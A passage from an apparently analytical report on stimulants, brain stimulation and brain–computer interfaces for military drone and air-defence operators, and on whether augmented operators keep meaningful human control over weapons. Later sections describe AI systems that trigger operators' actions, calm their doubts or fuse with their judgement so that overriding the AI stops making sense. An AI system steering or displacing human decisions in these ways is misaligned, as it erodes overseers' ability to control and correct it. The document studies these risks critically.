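Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, are more favourable. They found that modafinil consistently improved attention, learning and executive functions on complex tests. In *Cognitive enhancing effects of modafinil in healthy volunteers*, for example, 60 rested men took either modafinil or a placebo, and those on the drug planned better and were quicker to stop a response they had begun. But Battleday and Brem list a few studies in which modafinil reduced divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different ideas. That could matter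 to an operator who needs to think of an innocent explanation for a suspicious track.

Stimulants do not always make people faster. *Modafinil Increases the Latency of Response in the Hayling Sentence Completion Test* reports that people on modafinil took longer to answer. The extra time might be useful if people spent it checking for mistakes, but in this trial their answers were no more accurate.

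### More effort on a hard problem

Short laboratory tests may not show what happens when a problem has no obvious solution. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) therefore gave 40 adults a puzzle called the knapsack problem. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pick the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. A pilot sharing out a few missiles among several threats faces a similar choice.

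Picking the items with the most value per kilogram is a natural way to start, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose the limit is ten kilograms. One item weighs six kilograms and is worth 12 points, and two others weigh five kilograms and are worth nine points each. The first item has the best ratio, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others. Taking the other two instead gives the best total, 18 points.

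Over four visits at least a week apart, each volunteer took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil and a placebo, one per visit. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which was which. Ninety minutes after each dose, the volunteers worked on eight puzzles, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

People on methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and moved items in or out about six more times. Dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and seven moves. The increases with modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. But the drugs made no significant difference to how often people found the best set, which was about half the time, and they very slightly lowered the average value of people's answers.

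Bowman and colleagues also measured how much value people gained per move. All three drugs reduced this by as much as making the puzzle 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. This is partly because anyone who makes more moves to reach the same value gains less per move. But the first full set that people put together on the drugs also had less in common with the best one. Extra moves made later cannot explain that, so the drugs probably did make people less systematic.

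People who gained more per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while weaker performers tended to rise above average. If the same happened with operators, stimulants would do most harm to the people an air force had picked for their skill. The result may not apply to operators, because the volunteers came from a university campus, the puzzle was not part of anyone's job, and almost nobody ran out of time.

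### Knowing how well one is doing

An operator who notices that they are struggling can hand over a drone or ask for a second opinion. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) tested whether people who had gone without sleep could still judge their own performance. Those given a placebo performed worse but still judged their performance well. Those given dextroamphetamine also judged theirs well, but those given modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after a dose. *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* reports that, after a night awake, modafinil improved driving somewhat but may also have made drivers overconfident.

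Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, tested 11 Belgian military student pilots. The pilots stayed up all night at home twice, once with two 200 mg doses of modafinil and once with a placebo they believed was slow-release caffeine. At 4 a.m. their average reaction time was 333 milliseconds on modafinil and 383 on the placebo. They also had about three lapses of attention in ten minutes on modafinil, compared with 12 on the placebo.

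The pilots rated their own performance before and after each test. On the placebo, these ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their reaction times (−0.35 before the test and −0.47 after it), but on modafinil there was no significant correlation. Four pilots said at some point during the modafinil trial that they would be unsafe to fly, compared with seven during the placebo trial, but nobody tested whether they were right.

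This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it may seem. Van Cutsem and colleagues point out that performance varied much less on modafinil, which left less variation for the ratings to track. All 11 pilots also correctly identified when they had taken it. At 4 p.m. the next day, they felt sleepier after modafinil than after the placebo but reacted faster, which is the opposite of overconfidence. How the pilots felt seems to have been a poor guide to their performance in both directions.

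The evidence is even thinner for rested people. Van Cutsem and colleagues cite one study that found only a trend towards mild overconfidence. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that methylphenidate improved people's sense of wellbeing but not their test scores, although many were already scoring close to the maximum.

### What sleep loss does to judgement

A rested operator has little to gain from a stimulant, but a tired one may have lost some judgement that a stimulant could restore. Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops’ Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010) describes a Norwegian study of 71 officer cadets, who were more likely to go "by the book" on moral dilemmas after sleeping two and a half hours a night for five days. According to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, the cadets with the highest moral-reasoning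 scores when rested lost the most. Going by the book is often right for an operator with rules of engagement to follow, but armed forces keep people in the loop partly to handle cases the rules don't foresee.

*Battlefield ethics training* notes other work suggesting that tired people are less likely to notice that a decision raises a moral issue. They may also take longer to decide. *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* found that sleep loss made it harder for people to combine emotion and reasoning. William Killgore, who led the research, told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that people took longer to resolve personal moral dilemmas, but that this did not mean their morality had declined. An air defence operator with ten seconds to decide could still run out of time.

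Tired people also find it hard to change their minds. In an experiment described in Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, 13 people stayed awake for 62 hours while another group slept normally. Numbers flashed on a screen, and participants had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. They had to learn from feedback which numbers called for a response, and partway through the researchers swapped the right answers. *Feedback Blunting* (2015) reports that sleep loss impaired people's ability to adjust to this kind of change. A missile crew needs that ability when a track they have labelled hostile starts to behave like an airliner.

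Sleep loss also seems to affect people's appetite for risk. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. Even a milder shortage may matter, since one experiment cited in *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* found that people cheated more after a week of sleeping five or six hours a night.

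There is less evidence that stimulants can reverse all this. Killgore, Kahn-Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Sustaining executive functions during sleep deprivation*, wrote that stimulants appeared to restore simple alertness, but that it was unclear whether they restored planning and decision-making. The review *Sleep deprivation* cites two later studies with more encouraging results. In one, 400 mg of modafinil reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. In the other, modafinil improved risk judgement in sleep-deprived pilots.

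Brain scans may explain why tired people benefit more. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The differences were mainly in brain networks involved in arousal and reward, and they resembled those seen in children who slept longer. Five healthy adults showed similar changes after taking methylphenidate. Among the children, stimulants were associated with better grades and test scores only in those who had ADHD or slept too little, but with faster reactions regardless. The children were not randomly assigned to take the drugs, and the evidence about pilots is only indirect. Still, the results fit the idea that stimulants increase wakefulness and drive, which helps most when a person is short of them.

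### Stimulation and risk-taking

In the US Army's tDCS trial on 27 rested soldiers, Duffy and colleagues tested executive function as well as attention, by having the soldiers check pairs of digits and symbols against a key. The soldiers were faster and more accurate with real current than with sham stimulation, whichever direction the current flowed. But with the cathode over the left prefrontal cortex, they could remember fewer digits in a row. The men's average fell from 6.4 to 5.5, while the women's hardly changed.

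About an hour after the stimulation, the soldiers made five choices between a smaller sum of imaginary money now and a larger one later. The choices give a discount rate, *k*, which measures how quickly a reward loses value as the wait for it grows. In the standard formula, an amount *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth *A* / (1 + *kD*) today. The men's average *k* was 0.016 after sham stimulation and 0.084 after stimulation with the anode over the target area. That difference reduces the present value of $100 due in 30 days from about $68 to about $28.

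Duffy and colleagues report this as a statistically significant increase in risk-taking, but the women's average fell slightly, from 0.025 to 0.022. The men's scores after stimulation varied so much (standard deviation 0.243) that one man could account for the whole increase. If ten of the 11 men in the analysis had scored about 0.01 and the other about 0.82, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly those reported.

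The test also measures impatience more directly than willingness to take risks, and Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that its link to real-life impulsiveness is controversial. A separate test of whether the soldiers could stop themselves from responding showed no change. The trial is a reason to measure risk-taking in future studies, but it does not establish that tDCS makes soldiers reckless.

But trade-offs of this kind are plausible. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. A trial that measures only the ability the intervention is meant to improve would miss such an impairment.

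### Restoring, raising or changing an operator

The case for drugs is strongest when an operator is already exhausted and nobody can take over. The French army let its doctors prescribe modafinil to pilots and mechanics in the 1991 Gulf War, and Van Cutsem and colleagues list the United States, India, Singapore and the Netherlands among the countries that now allow it for sleep-deprived military pilots. The researchers recommend testing each pilot on the drug beforehand, because some of the Belgian students benefited much more than others. These differences held steady through the trial, but each student took modafinil on only one night, so the trial cannot show whether the same people would benefit next time. An air force that ran such tests could also check how well pilots judge their own performance on the drug, and have somebody else decide whether they are fit to continue.

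A rested operator would probably gain little from drugs or stimulation, and a skilled one might perform worse. Van Cutsem and colleagues cite a review which concluded that armed forces should ban modafinil as a performance enhancer except during occasional sleep loss, because too little is known about its risks and benefits. That seems sensible, since the drug's main proven effect is to keep people awake.

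A treatment might also change what an operator is inclined to do. Bowman and colleagues cite an experiment in which high stakes did less to deter participants from persisting with risky choices when they had taken methylphenidate. Suppose an operator correctly fires on 84 percent of missiles and wrongly fires on 16 percent of airliners. In the standard model of signal detection, if a treatment made this operator half a standard deviation readier to fire, they would fire on 93 percent of missiles and 31 percent of airliners. The operator would be no better at telling missiles from airliners, but a test that counted only missiles would show an improvement.

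A commander under missile attack might accept that exchange, but can already make it by changing the rules of engagement. The whole crew can read those rules, and a new order can reverse the change at once. A drug could shift the operator's threshold without anyone noticing, and the shift might last until the dose wore off.

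## Could a brain–computer interface let a person keep up with a machine?

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is meant to shorten the path between an operator's brain and the machine by replacing manual controls and perhaps screens, whereas drugs and brain stimulation are meant to make the brain itself work better. Some US defence researchers think BCIs may become the only way for people to stay involved in decisions at machine speed.

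### The case for connecting brains to machines

Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) give the strongest version of the argument in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They expect future operators to have more data to absorb, less time to decide and more robots to supervise. Some American writers think AI will make war too fast for humans to make the decisions, which they call "hyperwar". Some Chinese writers call this a "battlefield singularity". Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that, if these writers are right, an interface may be the only way for people to stay effectively involved and keep pace with machines, and would then be the central strategic advantage in war.

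Binnendijk and colleagues do not argue that hyperwar is coming, and they leave open whether an interface would let people make meaningful decisions at that speed.

In July 2018, technical experts and current and former officers tested the idea in a one-day game. They could choose from several imagined future interfaces while clearing a building and responding to an ambush. They often chose to use one, especially to share decisions with a machine or to control machines directly. One player pointed out that a leader clearing a building needs to know who is scared or dead without spending time talking. But the second mission, which included automated lethal weapons, raised doubts about whether an interface could overcome the time a person needs to decide. Because the interfaces were imaginary, the game shows what officers would want from one but provides little evidence about whether anyone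 can build it.

Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) take a more confident view in *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, a study published by a US Army research centre. They examined four technologies, including artificial eyes and ears, and singled out a two-way link with the brain as revolutionary. They argue that complicated controls and the limited information a workstation can convey hold back today's drone operators. An implant would replace the joystick and keyboard and feed the drones' findings back to the operator. They expected pilots, drone operators and special forces to be using such implants by 2030, with wider use by 2050.

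That timetable looks optimistic. The reviewers for the British–German study, writing two years later, did not expect two-way interfaces even by 2050. Elise Annett and James Giordano, a co-author of *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, have since argued that a veto over the final strike comes too late to control an automated system. Sending the veto faster would not solve that problem.

### Reading from the brain and writing to it

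A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to pick up the electrical activity of neurons. A computer cleans up the signal and extracts the features that change with the user's intention. Software trained on earlier recordings then matches those features to a command and sends it to the machine. Binnendijk and colleagues describe a quadriplegic woman who used such an implant to operate a flight simulator.

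An interface can also send information to the brain. It stimulates neurons to produce a sensation, and the user learns what the sensation means. In one experiment, a person received navigation information from a simulated light aircraft through an implant. In another, researchers read signals from one person's brain, sent them over the internet and stimulated a second person's brain, but the messages were as basic as "move left" in a video game. Both experiments are a long way from conveying a picture of a battle.

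Implanted electrodes get a clear signal because they sit close to the neurons. But the surgery can cause bleeding, infection or brain damage. Scar tissue and corrosion also gradually weaken the signal, and Binnendijk and colleagues reported in 2020 that most implanted sensors lasted two to five years. Electrodes on the scalp avoid surgery but make it harder to tell which neurons are firing.

Both kinds need regular recalibration, because neurons change their firing patterns and shift slightly relative to the electrodes. The decoding software may also fail when the user's task changes. A pilot whose quiet patrol has just become a fight cannot stop to recalibrate the way a paralysed person moving a cursor at home can.

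### Which delays would an interface remove?

In the earlier example of a missile approaching a ship, the operator needed 13 seconds. Here is what a very good interface might save, again with illustrative figures:

| Stage | Without interface | With interface | What the interface removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 6 seconds | 5 seconds | Some searching of the screen |
| Deliberation | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Nothing |
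| Action | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | Most of the hand movement |
| Total | 13 seconds | 10.5 seconds | |

According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the brain takes at most a tenth of a second to process a complex image. The operator spends most of the six seconds working out what the symbol means from the object's speed, height and position and whatever else is nearby. An interface could deliver those facts sooner, but the operator would still have to combine them.

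People take longer to choose when they have more options. The psychologist William Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains. For *n* equally likely options, the time is roughly *a* + *b* × log₂(*n*), where *a* is the time spent seeing and moving and *b* is the time needed per bit of choice. A brain–computer interface mainly reduces *a*. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the rate in such experiments at about five bits per second, so *b* is about 0.2 seconds. Narrowing eight options to two would therefore save about 0.4 seconds, and software can do that on an ordinary screen.

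The interface would cut the time the ship's crew needs from 18 seconds to 15.5, about the same gain as from a drug that made the operator a fifth faster at everything. The interface would still be useless against the missile that flies twice as fast.

The pilot with five drones could gain more. In the earlier queueing example, a pilot who averages five seconds per decision answers after 30 seconds on average. If an interface cut half a second from each decision, that average would fall to 18 seconds. This is the best practical argument for an interface, but the device would have to be reliable. If it misread one command in ten and each mistake took five seconds to correct, the corrections would add an average of half a second per decision and cancel the gain.

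Armed forces can sometimes save more time by moving the operator closer to the drones than by using a brain–computer interface. Enemark notes that sending drone video and commands by satellite between continents adds a few seconds, which is more than an interface would save on many commands. A pilot flying beside the drones avoids most of that delay.

### How fast are the devices?

Researchers often compare interfaces by throughput in bits per second. In 2026, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a wearable device directly against a mouse. The table compares those results with older figures for implants and ordinary human output. The typing, speech and individual implant results come from Zheng and Meister, and the general ranges and the tapping figure come from *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces*,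 a 2021 review.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers, wearable (2026) | | 0.32–0.47 |
| Typical scalp devices (2021) | | up to 0.5 |
| Commercial implants (2021) | | under 3 |
| Implant decoding intended handwriting (2021) | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Implant decoding intended speech (2023) | 62 words per minute | about 5 |
| Mouse (2026) | | 4.78–6.37 |
| Tapping with a finger | | about 10 |
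| Expert typing | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 words per minute | 13 |

The figure of five bits for the speech implant assumes five characters per word and one bit per character, as Zheng and Meister do for typing. The rates are only roughly comparable, because pointing at a target and producing English are different tasks. But the Brainfingers test compared the device with a mouse on the same task, and the mouse was at least ten times faster at every level of difficulty.

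Implants look much more useful for people who cannot move or speak, because they may have no other way to communicate. A healthy operator already has a mouse or microphone that works. However, the implant results in the table are several years old, and *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reports that recent systems can decode attempted speech at high rates. Implants may well catch up with typists. An operator who needs both hands for flying could then find one useful, although voice commands also leave the hands free.

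Makers of implants often quote a much larger number. Binnendijk and colleagues describe tiny implants, presented in 2019, that could send data out of the brain at up to ten megabits per second. That is a million times faster than a typist, but it is a measure of recorded brain activity, not of what a person has decided to communicate. Jiang separates three quantities: how much activity the device can record, how much of it software can interpret, and how much the user can select and confirm as a message. Adding electrodes directly increases the first. It can also improve the other two by reducing errors, but with diminishing returns, because the person forms new intentions no faster than before.

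### The limit of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that people act, perceive and think at about ten bits per second in almost everything they do. They start with an expert typist, who types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, and the typist produces about ten bits per second. The typist slows down sharply on random text, which lacks that predictability.

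The fingers might be what limits people's speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Solving it took only slightly longer than studying it. If slow hands were holding competitors back, solving should have taken far longer.

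Other feats give similar figures. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and professional players of the video game StarCraft process about 10 bits per second. When AI systems play people at StarCraft in tournaments, the organisers slow the AI to a pace people can sustain.

The senses, by contrast, collect about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister think the gap exists partly because the senses work on many things in parallel, while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. Someone who faces two tasks at once has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. If five drones sent their data straight into a pilot's brain, the pilot would probably still have to think about one drone at a time.

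Bypassing the screen would not remove this limit. *Vision* (2025) reports that the eye sends about a megabyte of information to the brain every second, while people recognise only about 40 bits of it. Some of this loss happens in the brain. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that users of their proposed artificial eye would have to learn to interpret a raw stream of data.

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he considers fingers too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". People could think any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as if they could think them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone instead of an implant.

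### Objections to the measure

The number depends heavily on the method. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word was in nearly 660,000 words of recorded English conversation, and estimated 13 bits per second. An earlier study of 17 languages found 39. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. "About ten" should therefore be read as "between five and 50". The argument still holds, because even 50 bits per second is far slower than a computer.

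*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a more serious objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of the body. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, gives a rough estimate of the information in a person's posture. If each of 14 major groups of joints has ten possible positions and is recorded ten times a second, describing the posture takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This is probably too high, because it treats the joints as independent when people tend to move them together, but it still illustrates that the body does more than a person consciously decides.

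This could matter for flying, because a pilot in turbulence makes constant small corrections without thinking, and an interface that used that skill might control a drone more smoothly than spoken instructions could. Deciding whether to attack is different because it is a conscious task. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei himself called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". Paradromics also acknowledges that the mind looks much more limited than the body, even though it sells faster connections to the brain.

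Jiang points out that existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out that the brain forms plans faster than the body can carry them out. The speedcubing result is evidence against that idea but does not settle it. Better implants may eventually allow a direct test.

For military operators, the figure's main weakness is that it does not predict how long a decision takes. A yes-or-no veto carries at most one bit, so at ten bits per second it should take a tenth of a second. Nobody can work out that quickly whether an ambiguous radar track is an airliner, because the operator has to weigh all the evidence first. In the US Air Force's multitasking trial, people who received no real stimulation levelled off at about one bit per second. That test counted bits differently, but it suggests that a computer mouse already has capacity to spare.

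### Acting before deliberation

An interface could save more time if it didn't wait for the operator to finish deciding. Binnendijk and colleagues describe "cortically coupled" AI, in which a computer detects a person's reaction from brain activity and uses it without a deliberate command.

In *Cortically Coupled Computer Vision for Rapid Image Search*, Gerson, Parra and Sajda (2006) showed five people about ten pictures per second while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Pictures containing a target produced a recognisable response. A computer used that response to re-sort each set of 2,500 pictures, and on average it moved 92 percent of the targets into the first 250.

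This is a good use of a fast and imperfect signal, because an analyst can then examine the 250 pictures properly. But it leaves 8 percent of the targets among the other 2,250, where a hurried analyst may never look. The response also shows only that something caught the person's attention, not that the person has judged it to be a lawful target or wants anyone to attack it.

Jiang makes the same distinction for commands. The brain may prepare an action and then cancel it, or activate a word that the person never meant to say. A speech interface therefore has to separate what users want to say from what they are only reading or imagining. With weapons, such a mistake could kill someone. Binnendijk and colleagues imagined a device that could launch a weapon "simply by exercising a thought", but an operator has to think about an attack in order to reject it. A safe interface would need a separate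 act of confirmation, which would use up some of the time saved.

Another way to act sooner is to stimulate the muscles. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked people to react to a target on a screen and used an electric current to move their muscles just before they would have moved on their own. When the current came 160 milliseconds after the target appeared, people reacted about 80 milliseconds faster than usual but still tended to feel that they had started the movement. When the current came much earlier, they lost that feeling.

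Eighty milliseconds is very little in air defence, since a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers only 72 metres in that time. The more important result is that people can feel responsible for an action that a machine started. In the experiment, the machine triggered a response to the target that everyone already intended to make. If a weapon system triggered the operator's finger whenever it detected a threat, the software would determine what counted as a threat. The operator might sincerely report having chosen to fire at an airliner that the software had selected.

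Emanuel and colleagues imagine something similar on a larger scale. They suggest that by 2050 a network of light-emitting threads under the skin might control a soldier's muscles, moving the limbs so that a novice could perform a task like a professional. This might save someone from a falling object. If the network also aimed and fired a rifle, the soldier would be more like a component of the weapon than its operator.

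### What faster commands give an operator

Speed helps most when the operator already knows what to do. Suppose a pilot has approved a strike and then sees a civilian walk into the target area. The pilot doesn't need to deliberate, so a faster abort command could save a life. An interface might even detect the pilot's alarm and pause the attack before the pilot orders it. Binnendijk and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers used scalp recordings to correct a robot's mistakes, which suggests how this might work. A false alarm would usually cause only a short delay, so the system could act on a weak signal. Doing the same on a ship under missile attack would be riskier, because an unnecessary pause could sink the ship.

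Speed helps much less when the operator has misunderstood the situation. An implant would only have sent the Patriot officer's mistaken "ready" order sooner. A two-way interface might also influence the judgement it is supposed to transmit. Kamienski warns in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* that this could happen without the user noticing.

Interfaces would also give an enemy something new to attack. Brain signals are weak, and Binnendijk and colleagues warn that an enemy might jam or intercept them, or conceivably send false ones. Participants in their game wanted troops to keep their radios and stay in practice with older methods. This backup works only if people can still do the job without an interface. If an air force gave each pilot as many drones as an interface allowed, a pilot whose interface failed in combat would have more drones than anyone could supervise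 without one.

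## Does a decision by an augmented operator count as meaningful human control?

An augmented operator might act in time and still not be in control, because the drug or device could have partly determined the decision. Most writers on meaningful human control have said little about this, because they worried about the weapon's software and did not question the operator's mind.

### What each account requires

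Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the paper that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", sets three requirements for it. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system suggested a particular object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 applies these requirements to individual attacks, so control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each needed separate thought.

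A drunk operator could arguably meet all three requirements. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for UN delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) address the operator's state of mind more directly. They argue that a person has no real control if they press "fire" at a computer's prompt "without cognitive clarity or awareness". They also require a chance to intervene in time, but they allow another system or process to intervene when events move too fast for a person.

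Horowitz and Scharre set three conditions, and the requirement for testing matters most here. If a drug or an implant changes how people use a weapon, trials with unaugmented operators don't show that augmented operators can control it.

The most detailed account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that produced their decision responds to reasons and is their own. The process only has to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. Fischer and Ravizza say that potent drugs and direct manipulation of the brain can excuse a person who is not to blame for being in that state.

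Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to weapons by treating the people, the software and the interfaces as one decision process. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. If children are at the target, it must register them, and if they are not there, it must not report them. If the people in charge would hold fire because of the children, the weapon must hold fire.
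- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different, so a good record is not enough to show it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Similarly, an operator who approves every target the software suggests will have a perfect record until the software makes a mistake.

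Tracing requires one person to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know the limits but consider the weapon's use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The person who meets it does not have to be the operator, so a weapon can be under a commander's control even if its operator is not responsible for what it does.

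### An operator on a stimulant

Suppose an air defence operator who has been awake for 24 hours takes modafinil and regains roughly normal attention. Taking the drug does not by itself remove the operator's control. Wolfendale (2008), in *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, points out that caffeine and nicotine also change people's mental states, and nobody thinks coffee drinkers are less responsible for what they do. A substance undermines responsibility only if it damages the capacity to reflect on one's options or to act on the result.

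After a night without sleep, modafinil seems mostly to do the opposite. An operator who notices on the drug that a track is in an airliner's corridor, and would otherwise have missed it, is responding better to reasons and passes every test above. The main reservation is that modafinil may make tired people overconfident, and overconfident operators may not hand over when they should. The evidence for this effect, discussed earlier, is weak.

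The simpler tests could miss a drug that also made the operator readier to take risks, though there is little evidence that stimulants do this in soldiers. The operator would still have the information, be awake and clear-headed, fire deliberately and be able to answer for it afterwards, so Article 36 and Roff and Moyes would have no obvious reason to object. Yet in the earlier illustration, a modest shift in readiness to fire roughly doubled the share of airliners the operator shot at.

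It is less clear whether this operator meets the tracking condition. The operator still holds fire when the evidence for an airliner is strong, which may be responsive enough. Officers who are naturally bolder than others are still in control of what they do. But an operator's threshold for firing should reflect somebody's judgement about how to weigh the lives on an airliner against those on a ship. If the drug moves the threshold and nobody has changed that judgement, the weapon no longer responds to the reasons it is meant to.

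Tracing depends on who knew about the drug's effect. If the commander knew and wanted a more aggressive crew, the weapon is still under human control, though the commander has more control than the operator. This may be a terrible use of control, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly makes an unlawful attack with an indiscriminate weapon has meaningful control of that weapon. If none of the commander, the doctor and the operator could have known what the drug would do, nobody met the tracing condition.

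Wolfendale's main example is propranolol, a beta blocker that researchers have studied as a way to prevent traumatic memories. In one experiment, people who took it before an upsetting story later remembered the details but had flat emotional responses to them. In another, people on the drug were less aware of negative information in a gambling task, which changed how they judged risks. Wolfendale argues that emotions help people notice what matters morally about a situation. An operator on such a drug might know that a school is beside the target but give it too little weight.

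Enemark reports Wolfendale's further argument that some performance-enhancing drugs might cause dissociation, a state in which people feel detached from what they are doing. A soldier in that state might commit an atrocity without being fully aware of it. Other writers link this risk to some amphetamines. A severely dissociated operator would fail even a lenient test of control, because the decision would not be properly conscious. But the argument applies only to drugs and doses that cause dissociation, and it is not evidence that an ordinary dose of modafinil does. Wolfendale wants researchers to test for effects on moral judgement before armed forces start using a drug.

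Even if soldiers' conduct matters more than their responsibility, good conduct can depend on their ability to reflect. Wolfendale considers a drug that makes soldiers less likely to commit war crimes, with commanders formally answering for what they do. The soldiers' good conduct would then depend entirely on good orders and good training, but commanders sometimes give criminal orders, which a soldier who can still reflect can refuse. This ability matters even more for operators, because armed forces keep them in the loop partly to catch other people's mistakes and the machine's.

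### Stimulation that switches itself on

An operator might wear a headset that detects falling attention and stimulates the brain to restore it. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) describes such "closed-loop" systems, in which AI records brain activity and adjusts the stimulation in response. The paper adds that even a device worn on the scalp may in practice be an implant if it changes how a person thinks. The operator would agree to wear the headset but would not choose when it stimulated the brain.

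Kamienski considers this worse than taking a stimulant, because people usually feel a stimulant working, and compares the device to autocorrect, which sometimes changes a person's intended words before they notice. Operators might not know what the software had inferred from their brain signals or how it had adjusted them, so they might not fully understand why they acted as they did.

This is a real difference, but it doesn't settle whether the decision is the operator's own. Nobody can follow their own attention from moment to moment. An unaugmented operator who spots a faint mark on a screen usually can't explain why it stood out. The tracing condition requires somebody who can understand what the system does and what may result, but that person doesn't have to follow every pulse of current.

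Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem with systems that steer aircraft away from collisions. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, although they can override it. They have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. An operator with a headset could likewise find out before a shift what triggers the stimulation, what it changes and how often it misfires. If the air force kept this secret, or did not know it, it would be much harder to say who was in control.

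Which mental states the device treats as faults matters more than whether the operator can feel it working. Suppose it also reduces anxiety, which Kamienski says such a system might detect. An operator becomes uneasy about a line of vehicles because it looks like a wedding party. The device detects the unease and calms the operator, who approves the strike. The device has suppressed a response to a good reason for holding fire, so the decision fails the tracking condition, even if the operator felt alert and in command throughout.

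A headset that responded only to drowsiness would avoid this problem if it could distinguish drowsiness from careful thought. Its designers would need to test that on people facing doubtful targets, because the software may misclassify an operator who stops to think as inattentive.

### A pilot linked to the drones' software

A two-way brain–computer interface would let the drones' software send information into the pilot's brain as well as receive commands from it. Moreno and colleagues report that DARPA, the US military research agency, has described its eventual aim as "BCI-AI fusion", in which a person and an AI system share control of a task.

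Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, argue that this kind of technology could preserve human control. As Enemark quotes them, "cyborg and neurocognitive battle networks" could keep an operator in the loop, applying legal and ethical judgement, and so close the gap in responsibility. A pilot with a faster connection to the drones might be able to judge in time when an unaided pilot cannot. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle think the technology also needs a collaborative form of command and rules of "cyborg ethics" to secure control and responsibility.

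Meaningful human control depends mostly on those conditions. Judging by the earlier timings, a faster connection would do little to shorten deliberation. *Weaponising neurotechnology* (2014) argues that reviewing decisions thoroughly enough to keep neurotechnological weapons lawful would use up the time they were designed to save. If so, an air force could not count on having both speed and judgement.

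Enemark goes further and argues that a two-way link would destroy the control it was meant to protect. The argument has four steps:

1. The interface sends the AI's data straight into the pilot's brain, without a screen or the senses in between.
2. The pilot comes to feel "at one" with the AI, which Enemark calls cognitive convergence.
3. The idea of overriding the AI then stops making sense to the pilot.
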